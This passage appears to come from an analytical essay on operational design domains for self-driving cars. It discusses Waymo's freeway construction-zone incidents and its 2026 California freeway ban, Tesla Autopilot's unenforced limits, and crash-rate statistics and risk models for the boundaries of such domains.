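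The rules make it easier to shrink a domain than to widen it. The DMV can immediately remove a road type, an area or a kind of weather from the domain if it finds an "imminent hazard". The manufacturer gets the restriction lifted by submitting data showing it has dealt with the problem. The DMV can therefore respond more narrowly than it did in October 2023, when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether after the dragging incident.

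Local emergency officials can also move the boundary temporarily. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes electronic messages that declare an area off limits during an emergency. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. A fire chief could use such a message to clear robotaxis from the streets around a burning substation. It would help less with cars already stuck at a junction waiting for a remote assistant, because they can't determine how to move.

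### How an operator adds snow

In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo described one expansion as it prepared for winter weather. The account is the company's own and gives no error rates or weather limits, so it is better evidence of the procedure than of how well the cars drive in snow.

Waymo's engineers began by distinguishing a light dusting of snow from a whiteout, and snow-covered roads from icy patches. They also include the snow that builds up along the roadside. Falling snow interferes with the sensors, ice lengthens the stopping distance, and a bank of ploughed snow can hide a child. A single "snow" attribute would not capture these differences. To gather examples, Waymo says it drove "tens of thousands of miles" in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.

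The second step was to change the vehicle. Waymo added heating elements and cleaning equipment to keep the sensors clear, and trained its software to distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. When the system detects less grip, the car slows down, and it brakes and accelerates more gently. Each car also shares the weather conditions it detects with the rest of the fleet in the city. Slowing down when there is less grip is a conditional limit, like the lower speed on wet roads in the shuttle's formula, and it works only if the car classifies the surface correctly.

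Waymo then tested the system on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. The closed courses let engineers make a car lose traction on ice without endangering anyone. Simulation covers events too rare to wait for, such as the heavy snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025. Both are necessary because tens of thousands of miles spread over many kinds of snow include few miles of each kind.

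The last step was to decide when to run the service. Waymo promises "clear guidelines about when our vehicles will operate based on local conditions". Adding snow to the domain therefore moves the boundary from no snow to some amount of snow. The company has to choose that amount, measure the snow and keep the cars parked when there is more. If it had listed snow as a restricted condition in California, it would also have to ask the DMV to remove it from the list.

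### Freeway construction zones in 2026

Waymo's expansion onto freeways went less smoothly. The company tested on California's highways for years before offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By the following autumn, it allowed freeway driving in five of its operating areas.

Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones. Road crews had planned these closures in advance. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures.

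Those changes did not prevent the next failure. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes under construction by driving between the cones that closed the lane next to them. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

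On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 of its fifth-generation driving systems that could drive on freeways without a human. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), described the interim measure as a change to the "scope of vehicle operations". As with the floods, Waymo first shrank the domain and then worked on the software.

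This time Waymo updated the software quickly, starting on 16 June and reaching every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones more reliably and rank them above other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that it *might* be in a construction zone, which is sensible when detection is uncertain. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistants do more once a car had entered one. The return to freeways seems to have been gradual, since Holt (2026) still reported it as new on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

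On 5 November, 19 weeks after the return began, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers drive ahead of traffic to slow it or hold it back. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it.

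The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving from 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. A spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the department had found an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, and that the incursions had continued after the corrections that followed the May incidents. The restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

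The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets as well. The pause affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). Extending it beyond California was consistent, since a car in Miami running the same software would presumably have made the same mistakes.

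Waymo told ABC News (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026) that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It called the wider pause temporary and a chance "to evaluate our performance", and promised to work with the DMV on resuming freeway trips. Potter also quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

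The word "isolated" is hard to accept. The recall report and the DMV together describe 16 entries into construction zones, all on just four days. Cars with the same software tend to fail at the same closure, so the number of entries depends heavily on how many Waymos pass before somebody notices. But we can't tell from these figures whether the June update helped, because Waymo hasn't published how many closures the cars met before and after it, or how many they handled correctly. The three cars at Burlingame could still have failed even if the update had prevented nine failures in ten.

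Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. It has given no date. On 20 November, Anderson (2026) reported in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* that the pause was still in effect, and Waymo does not appear to have resumed driverless freeway trips by early December.

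### A boundary made of cones

Traffic cones close a lane only to drivers who understand what they mean, whereas a concrete barrier stops a car whether or not its software recognises the barrier. For a road with a 65 mph limit, the US government's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* allows gaps of up to 130 feet (about 40 metres) between cones along the straight part of a closure. At that spacing, a car travelling at the limit passes a cone about every 1.4 seconds and has plenty of room to drive between two of them.

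Suppose a developer excludes closed lanes from the ODD by adding a clause to the formula:

φ ∧ (closed lane = false)

If an ODD excludes roadworks but the car's perception system misses the cones, the monitor will not detect that the car has left its ODD, and the car will keep driving towards the road crew. The exclusion in the developer's document then has no effect on the road. California's certification that a vehicle cannot drive itself outside its ODD has the same weakness whenever the boundary depends on something the vehicle must recognise.

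If the domain included construction zones, the car would be allowed to drive through them, but it would still have to work out which lanes the crew had left open. The developer therefore needs a detector for cones and closure signs whether the domain includes construction zones or excludes them. Cones on a freeway are nearly as hard to specify completely as pedestrians, because crews set them out in different patterns, passing trucks knock them over, and cones stacked on the back of a truck don't mark a closed lane.

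If a highway agency publishes its schedule of planned closures, the company can put them on the map, and the cars can avoid them without having to recognise cones. This would have suited the planned zones in Phoenix. But it fails when a crew starts early or closes a different ramp, and it can't cover a traffic break, which exists only while an officer is performing it.

The second cause that Waymo gave concerns planning rather than perception. A car may recognise the cones and still drive between them because its software ranks another danger higher. In San Antonio, a Waymo also detected the floodwater and continued. A closure therefore limits where the car goes only if the software both detects it and plans around it.

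The DMV's restriction avoids both stages. A map can show which roads are freeways, so Waymo can enforce the new boundary without improving the detector. But the cars lose access to every mile of freeway, most of which has no construction at any given moment. Some trips will also move to surface streets, which have more pedestrians and junctions, so the restriction probably shifts part of the risk instead of removing it. The restriction is still reasonable when a company has twice announced a correction and its cars have again driven into places where people are working.

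### Autopilot and a limit that the car did not enforce

Tesla's Autopilot had a stated limit that a computer could easily check, but for years the car did not enforce it.

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla's manuals said that its steering function, Autosteer, was meant for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps and nobody crosses, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot near Williston, Florida, drove into the side of a lorry that was turning across a divided highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The highway had junctions where vehicles could cross, and Tesla had not designed the system to handle crossing traffic reliably.

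The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order a manufacturer to change its products, reported on the crash in September 2017. It recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five responded, but Tesla sent no formal reply for more than two years.

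In March 2019, a second driver died in much the same way in Delray Beach, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before his car, travelling at about 69 mph, hit a lorry crossing the highway. This road was also outside the stated conditions. During the investigation, Tesla told the NTSB that operational design domain limits did not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment.

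Tesla's argument is partly right, because under J3016 the driver of a Level 2 car decides when it is appropriate to use the system. But SAE still gives Level 2 features an ODD, and Tesla had described one in its manual. The argument also assumes that drivers know and respect the limits. The NTSB found that the Delray Beach driver had relied too much on the automation, and drivers have little reason to doubt a system that works smoothly on an unsuitable road.

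Tesla could have enforced the limit by using a digital map, which can usually distinguish a limited-access highway from a road with crossings, and making Autosteer unavailable on the second kind. The car wouldn't have needed to recognise a lorry, a cone or a pedestrian. Some drivers would have lost a feature they liked, and an error in the map would sometimes have switched it off on a suitable road. Drivers would have been inconvenienced in both cases, but they could still have steered the car themselves.

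In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, after a long investigation in which NHTSA concluded that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks on drivers using Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still use Autosteer on those other roads, so the update tightened supervision of drivers without moving the boundary.

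NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. At the same time, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had continued to crash. The agency also noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse it.

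## Whether a bounded domain is still an open world

The strongest argument for bounding a domain is that excluding a place removes every hazard found only there, including hazards nobody has listed. For example, a car that stays off freeways cannot mishandle a police traffic break, even if its developer has never heard of one. Tesla could have used a map to exclude places in this way.

### What exclusion can achieve

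*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's domain did not yet include freeways. In the human data for the same areas, 22 per cent of police-reported crash involvements happened on freeways and interstates. Some of that risk probably moved to surface streets, because Waymo's passengers still had to reach their destinations, but the cars could not be in a freeway crash.

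Bounding the domain also makes testing more relevant. If a developer can drive a million test miles, splitting them evenly among twenty combinations of road and weather gives each 50,000 miles. Limiting the domain to two combinations gives each 500,000, enough to expose failures a tenth as frequent.

A developer can close a small domain physically, as with the barriers beside an airport shuttle's track. Nobody can fence every street in a city, so the case for restricting robotaxis to a domain depends on how well they drive inside it.

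### Crash rates inside the domain

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. At the human rate, about 1,023 crashes would have injured someone over that distance, and Waymo had about 182. Crashes with a serious injury or a death would have numbered 58 at the human rate, and Waymo had 3.

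In a study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. They kept the incidents they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 22 per cent of the total. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, which they compared with crashes in 222 billion miles of human driving.

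Two other comparisons suggest the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims that also includes a benchmark for newer cars with modern driver assistance. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) covers 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the study's main results.

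| Source | Driverless miles | Compared with | Waymo's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Human drivers on surface streets, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Police-reported human crashes in the same urban areas, without freeways | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer with injury |
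| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | All human drivers | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Human drivers of newer cars | 86% fewer property claims, 90% fewer injury claims |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Human drivers in the same areas | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes |

The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of crashes that people don't report to the police, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues count only police reports, over a wider area and an earlier period, but they also leave out Waymo's minor incidents. The reduction in injury crashes is 90 per cent on Waymo's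 figures and still 76 per cent on theirs, although their benchmark is only about a fifth of Waymo's.

The advantage varies more between cities when crashes of all severities are counted. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher, though it had only two crashes there. The average human driver is a lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Injury counts also favour Waymo, because 31 of the 64 cars in the study's crashes had no occupants to hurt.

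Weather probably explains little of the gap. Waymo can park its cars in a storm while people keep driving, but only about 5 per cent of the human crashes happened on wet roads. The cities in Waymo's comparison get hardly any snow, so the figures provide no evidence about driving in snow.

Breaking crashes down by type is more informative. By Waymo's figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent and injury crashes with pedestrians by 93 per cent, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage and finds a pattern consistent with large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

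These figures also include crashes whose causes were missing from a list of ODD attributes. The comparison leaves out freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, so excluding them cannot explain the difference. City streets contain many things that such a list omits, and Waymo's cars still injure people there much less often than human drivers do.

### Why novelty survives inside the boundary

An ODD restricts the values of its attributes, but many different scenes share the same values. Suppose a street has 20 spots where something could stand and 50 kinds of thing that could stand in each. That gives 50<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>34</sup>, arrangements. All of them could occur on a dry road at noon inside the geofence, so excluding rain and darkness does not reduce the number. Most are harmless, and a good detector generalises across them, but the ODD does not identify which ones the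 detector will get wrong. Dario and colleagues found with their runway detector that a monitor that checks only the stated conditions can miss most of the model's failures.

The contents of a domain can also change, and Shakeri notes that new classes and attributes may emerge over time. A list of road users in an American city in 2015 would have left out rental electric scooters, which later arrived without changing the road type or the speed limit. ISO's warning that a definition will not be exhaustive therefore applies even to one that was once very good.

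Real collisions test the objection better than invented scenes, because anyone can invent a strange scene. Three collisions from 2018 and 2023 have detailed public accounts, and the question for each is whether a plausible ODD attribute would have kept the car away from the scene.

### A pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a human operator, but its automated driving system was in control.

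The car was within every limit Uber had set. According to the NTSB, these limits allowed urban and rural roads but not highways, speeds of up to 45 mph, and most weather except heavy rain and snow, and they did not restrict lighting conditions. The software engaged only on routes Uber had mapped, and the car was on one of them, an 11.2-mile loop. The road was dry and the street lights were on.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from roughly 110 metres away. At the system's braking limit of 7 m/s², the car needed less than 30 metres to stop. But the software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two before settling briefly on a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary.

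The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. By then the car could no longer avoid her, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

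Restricting the car to daylight would have prevented the test that evening but not fixed the cause. Radar and lidar, which work in the dark, had detected her, and the same software could have lost track of her at noon. A 25 mph limit would have made the impact less violent, but with 1.2 seconds of warning and the same one-second delay, the car would still have hit her.

An attribute based on where people may legally cross would have been misleading. Signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, so a map could have marked the road as having no crossing pedestrians. According to investigators quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A fence might have kept Herzberg off the road, but a written exclusion of jaywalkers would have required the car to recognise a jaywalker.

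### An articulated bus in San Francisco

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. The collision did moderate damage to the car and injured nobody. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives Cruise's explanation. The car detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one, and the software predicted that the front was still moving forward and would pull the rear along. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

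A developer could easily write "no articulated vehicles" into an ODD, and the car could have checked this condition, since it had detected both sections of the bus. But the exclusion is implausible for a taxi in San Francisco, where 716,000 people use the Muni transport system on an average weekday (Fortune, 2023). Cruise could have used a map to keep its cars off bus routes, but they would have lost access to many useful streets and still met articulated lorries on the others. Claims Journal (2023) reported that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, did not expect its cars to run into a city bus "under any conditions".

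A narrower exclusion would have needed to describe the whole sequence, in which the rear section of the bus hides the front section and the bus then slows. An engineer who knew to write that rule could have corrected the prediction instead. Cruise corrected it within two days and recalled the software in all 300 affected systems.

The bus and the street were not new, but Cruise had introduced the faulty behaviour in a software release on 12 January. A domain can therefore stay the same while the system inside it changes, and miles driven with the old software may provide little evidence about a fault in the new version.

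### A badly towed truck in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck was driving in a center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024). A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo was carrying passengers, and nobody was hurt.

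Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a lasting mismatch between the directions the two trucks faced, which led the software to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly. Waymo began updating its fleet on 20 December, finished on 12 January and filed the recall in February.

No plausible ODD attribute would have excluded this scene. A taxonomy could include towed vehicles, but keeping robotaxis away from all of them would require a live record of every tow truck in the city. An exclusion for improper towing would depend on the car detecting that something was wrong with the pair of trucks, which is close to the task it failed at. Of the three cases, this one is most like the power line across the shuttle's lane.

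| Collision | Attribute that would have excluded it | Why that attribute is a poor answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tempe, 2018 | Daylight only | The same software could lose track of a pedestrian in daylight |
| San Francisco, 2023 | No articulated vehicles | Such vehicles are common on city streets |
| Phoenix, 2023 | None that is plausible | The car would have to recognise improper towing |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in Tempe and the bus in San Francisco before the collisions, and Waymo blamed a prediction error for its collision with a pickup truck in Phoenix. A longer list of objects would not have prevented these collisions, because the objects were ordinary and the developers had failed to account for how they moved or were combined.

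Other recalls also involve ordinary objects and situations. *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024) reports that Waymo's software could fail to avoid a pole, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes its cars hitting chains and gates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but could then set off again while its lights were still flashing, because the software had determined that they might be in the bus's way. Stopping for school buses and not obstructing them are both sensible rules, and the failure came from the way they interacted.

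### How often something unseen could happen

A developer can put a limit on the rate of an event that has not happened yet. Suppose an event has a small probability *p* of occurring in each mile, independently of the other miles. The chance of driving *n* miles without it is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*pn*</sup>

If an event occurs at an average rate of *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without encountering it falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. After *n* miles without the event, the developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that its rate is below about 3/*n* per mile.

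This limit falls slowly for fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found none in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, so the true rate could still have been as high as one in 17 million miles. The human drivers in their data were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. To show a lower rate than that, Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 215 million miles, and two would raise it to about 286 million. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

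The calculation also assumes that every mile is equally informative, but each of Waymo's many software releases has driven only some of its 271.3 million miles.

The 3/*n* limit applies to one named event, such as a fallen power line. To estimate how often vehicles will meet kinds of event that nobody has named, statisticians can use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If *N* is the number of events observed and *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

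Pr(next event is a new kind) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

If a fleet records 1,000 unusual events and 300 of them are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is about 30 per cent. This is because an event picked at random from the 1,000 has a 30 per cent chance of being of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 999.

If those events came from 10 million miles, they occurred once every 10,000 miles on average. A fleet covering 100,000 miles a day would have about ten such events daily, three of them of a new kind. The share of new kinds would fall as the list grew, but a long list does not by itself mean that the domain is nearly closed.

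A developer can use the same estimate to measure how much a smaller domain helps. If 1,000 unusual events on a fenced campus included only 20 kinds that had occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next unusual event would be of a new kind would be 2 per cent. The developer would also need to compare how often unusual events happen on the campus and downtown, since surprises may matter less where they are rarer.

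The answer depends on how finely people sort the events. A sofa, a ladder and a mattress on the road may all be singletons if an analyst records them as three kinds, but they are three examples of one kind if the analyst records them all as "solid object in the lane". The broader category is reasonable if the car responds to all three in the same way and the response works. Recalls are unsuitable for the calculation because a company usually groups incidents with the same cause into one recall, so almost every recall looks unique.

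### Heavy-tailed surprises

Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that developers may be unable to reach acceptable safety by driving the vehicle and fixing surprises one at a time as they appear. A distribution of surprises has a heavy tail if very rare kinds are so numerous that together they account for much of the total. Fixing one of those kinds then hardly changes how often the vehicle encounters a surprise.

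Two hypothetical domains show the difference. In both, a car initially meets a surprise once every 10,000 miles. The developer drives 10 million miles in each, then perfectly fixes every kind of surprise the car met.

| | Few common kinds | Many rare kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of kinds | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once in 1 million miles | Once in 10 billion miles |
| Surprises expected in 10 million miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
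| Share of the original rate that remains after the fixes | 0.005% | 99.9% |

If kind *i* occurs at a rate of λ<sub>*i*</sub> per mile, the expected rate of surprises that remains after *n* miles is

Σ λ<sub>*i*</sub> e<sup>−λ<sub>*i*</sub>*n*</sup>

because e<sup>−λ<sub>*i*</sub>*n*</sup> is the chance that the developer has not yet encountered that kind. The Good–Turing estimate can help tell the two domains apart. Nearly every kind in the first would have recurred within 1,000 surprises, while nearly all the surprises in the second would be singletons. A result of 300 in 1,000 lies between these extremes.

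An ODD can remove the part of the tail that comes from excluded places, but Koopman's argument still applies if the remaining streets have a heavy tail.

Simulation partly addresses this problem, because it can find dangerous situations faster than cars encounter them on the road. *TeraSim* (2025) presents a simulator that generates continuous, naturalistic traffic instead of running a fixed set of scenarios. Its developers tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes. The simulated car crashed about 4.2 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison.

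The test gave the planner the true state of the traffic lights and surrounding objects, so it could not reveal a failure to recognise them. With realistic perception added, a simulator of this kind might have found the articulated-bus problem, which combined familiar movements in an awkward order. It seems less likely to have found the badly towed pickup unless someone had thought to model towing.

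A stronger reply is that the total harm from surprises can be measured even when a heavy tail makes them hard to fix. In the second invented domain, the cars will meet about 1,000 surprises in the next 10 million miles, as they did in the last 10 million. If they handled nearly all of the earlier ones without injuring anyone, that is good evidence about how they will handle the later ones, even though almost every kind will be new. Waymo similarly argues that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars could not handle many of the difficult situations that people meet.

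This reply works best when harm comes from many small, unrelated events, and less well for an event too rare to have happened yet but severe enough to change the average. A power cut or a faulty update can affect hundreds of cars at once, so even 271 million miles may include few independent examples of such events. Koopman's argument therefore seems right about fixing surprises one by one, but it does not show that the remaining risk must be unacceptable.

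### Which part of the risk a boundary controls

A simple formula separates the risk of driving inside the domain from the risk of leaving it:

*R* = (1 − *q*)·*r*<sub>in</sub> + *q*·[*d*·*r*<sub>fallback</sub> + (1 − *d*)·*r*<sub>out</sub>]

*R* is the average harm per mile, and *q* is the share of miles outside the domain. The vehicle detects a share *d* of those outside miles and responds with its fallback. The three values of *r* are the harm per mile inside the domain, during fallback, and on outside miles that the vehicle does not detect.

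For illustration, set *r*<sub>in</sub> at 1, so that the other rates are multiples of it. Let fallback be 5 times as risky and undetected driving outside the domain 1,000 times as risky. If the vehicle spends one mile in 1,000 outside and detects 90 per cent of those miles, then

*R* = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1,000) ≈ 1.10

About 91 per cent of the total comes from inside the domain, even though a mile of undetected driving outside is so much more dangerous. Other values of *q* and *d* give these totals:

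| Share of miles outside, *q* | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 6.02 | 2.04 | 1.14 |

Improving the monitor does little when exits from the domain are rare. In the main example, perfect detection would reduce *R* from 1.10 to about 1.00, while halving the risk inside the domain would reduce it to about 0.60. Detection matters more when exits are common. Once about 1 per cent of miles are driven outside the domain, those miles contribute as much harm as the rest if detection is 90 per cent, and more than four-fifths of the total if it is only 50 per cent.

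The formula also gives a test for excluding a condition. Suppose driving in heavy rain has a risk of *r* per mile, and the developer moves heavy rain outside the domain. If the cars still get caught in it as often as before, the risk becomes

*d*·*r*<sub>fallback</sub> + (1 − *d*)·*r*

This is lower than *r* only if *r* is greater than *r*<sub>fallback</sub>. If *r*<sub>fallback</sub> is 5, excluding rain that makes driving three times as risky would increase the harm. The developer does better by keeping the cars out of the rain, for example by parking them before a storm, because this reduces *q*.

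The Tempe, bus and towed-truck cases all belong in *r*<sub>in</sub>, since no stated condition was outside its limits. Better monitoring of the listed attributes would not have changed any of them. One could instead count anything unforeseen as outside the domain, as a restrictive definition does on paper. The harm would then move into *r*<sub>out</sub>, because the monitor would not detect the exit, but the total would be the same.

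Developers rarely have real values for *q* or *r*<sub>out</sub>, which this kind of average requires. A fleet operator can count the exits its vehicles detect, but needs an independent check, such as a later review of recordings, to find the ones they missed. The numbers here are invented, so they illustrate how the parts interact but don't measure the risk of any actual service.

### An acceptable rate of harm instead of a complete list

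The most persuasive answer to the objection is that safety has never required a complete list of what a driver might encounter. A human driver who meets a carnival dragon in the road can slow down without knowing what it is. Society accepts some rate of harm from human drivers, and a developer can aim for a lower rate by giving the vehicle good general responses to things it cannot identify.

In its safety case, Waymo aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", and it assesses each candidate release against acceptance criteria before deployment. Waymo (2026) says it has published these criteria. It also distinguishes this assessment from the crash comparisons, which it does not treat as proof that its cars are safe enough. Teoh and colleagues likewise warn that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a deployment safe.

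A general response would probably have helped in all three collisions. The car could track the measured position of any solid object, however it was classified, and brake when the gap is closing too fast. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and to brake hard even when that could only reduce the severity of a crash. The company told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact. With the bus and the pickup, too, the car could have relied more on the remaining distance and less on where it expected the vehicle to go.

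General caution has a drawback, which is why Uber had delayed emergency braking. A car that brakes for every plastic bag may be hit from behind. Waymo's record shows little sign of this problem so far. In two-vehicle crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human drivers' cars. There were only 13 such crashes, and the uncertainty ranges from a 65 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase. The data therefore make a large increase unlikely but do not establish a reduction.

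The response also depends on detecting that something solid is there. Waymo's collisions with chains and gates suggest that this is still a recognition problem, though an easier one than identifying every object.

Some hazards have no solid object in the car's path. A flooded lane may look open, the gap between two cones is wide enough to drive through, and a school bus with flashing lights may leave plenty of room to pass. The car has to recognize what these things mean. No single response is right for every surprise, either. Stopping helps in front of an unknown object but can block an ambulance. Pulling over clears the lane, but a Cruise car dragged a woman underneath it while pulling over. General responses therefore shorten the list of things a developer must specify, but some still have to be listed.

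An acceptable rate of harm also applies only to the domain in which it was measured. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to deploy, or to other companies. Waymo's own comparison covers only surface streets, because it has too few freeway miles for a separate one. The low injury rate on those streets was little help in predicting that its cars would drive into freeway construction zones. Each time a developer adds a type of road or weather, it needs new evidence about the rate of harm in those conditions, including harm from hazards nobody has listed.
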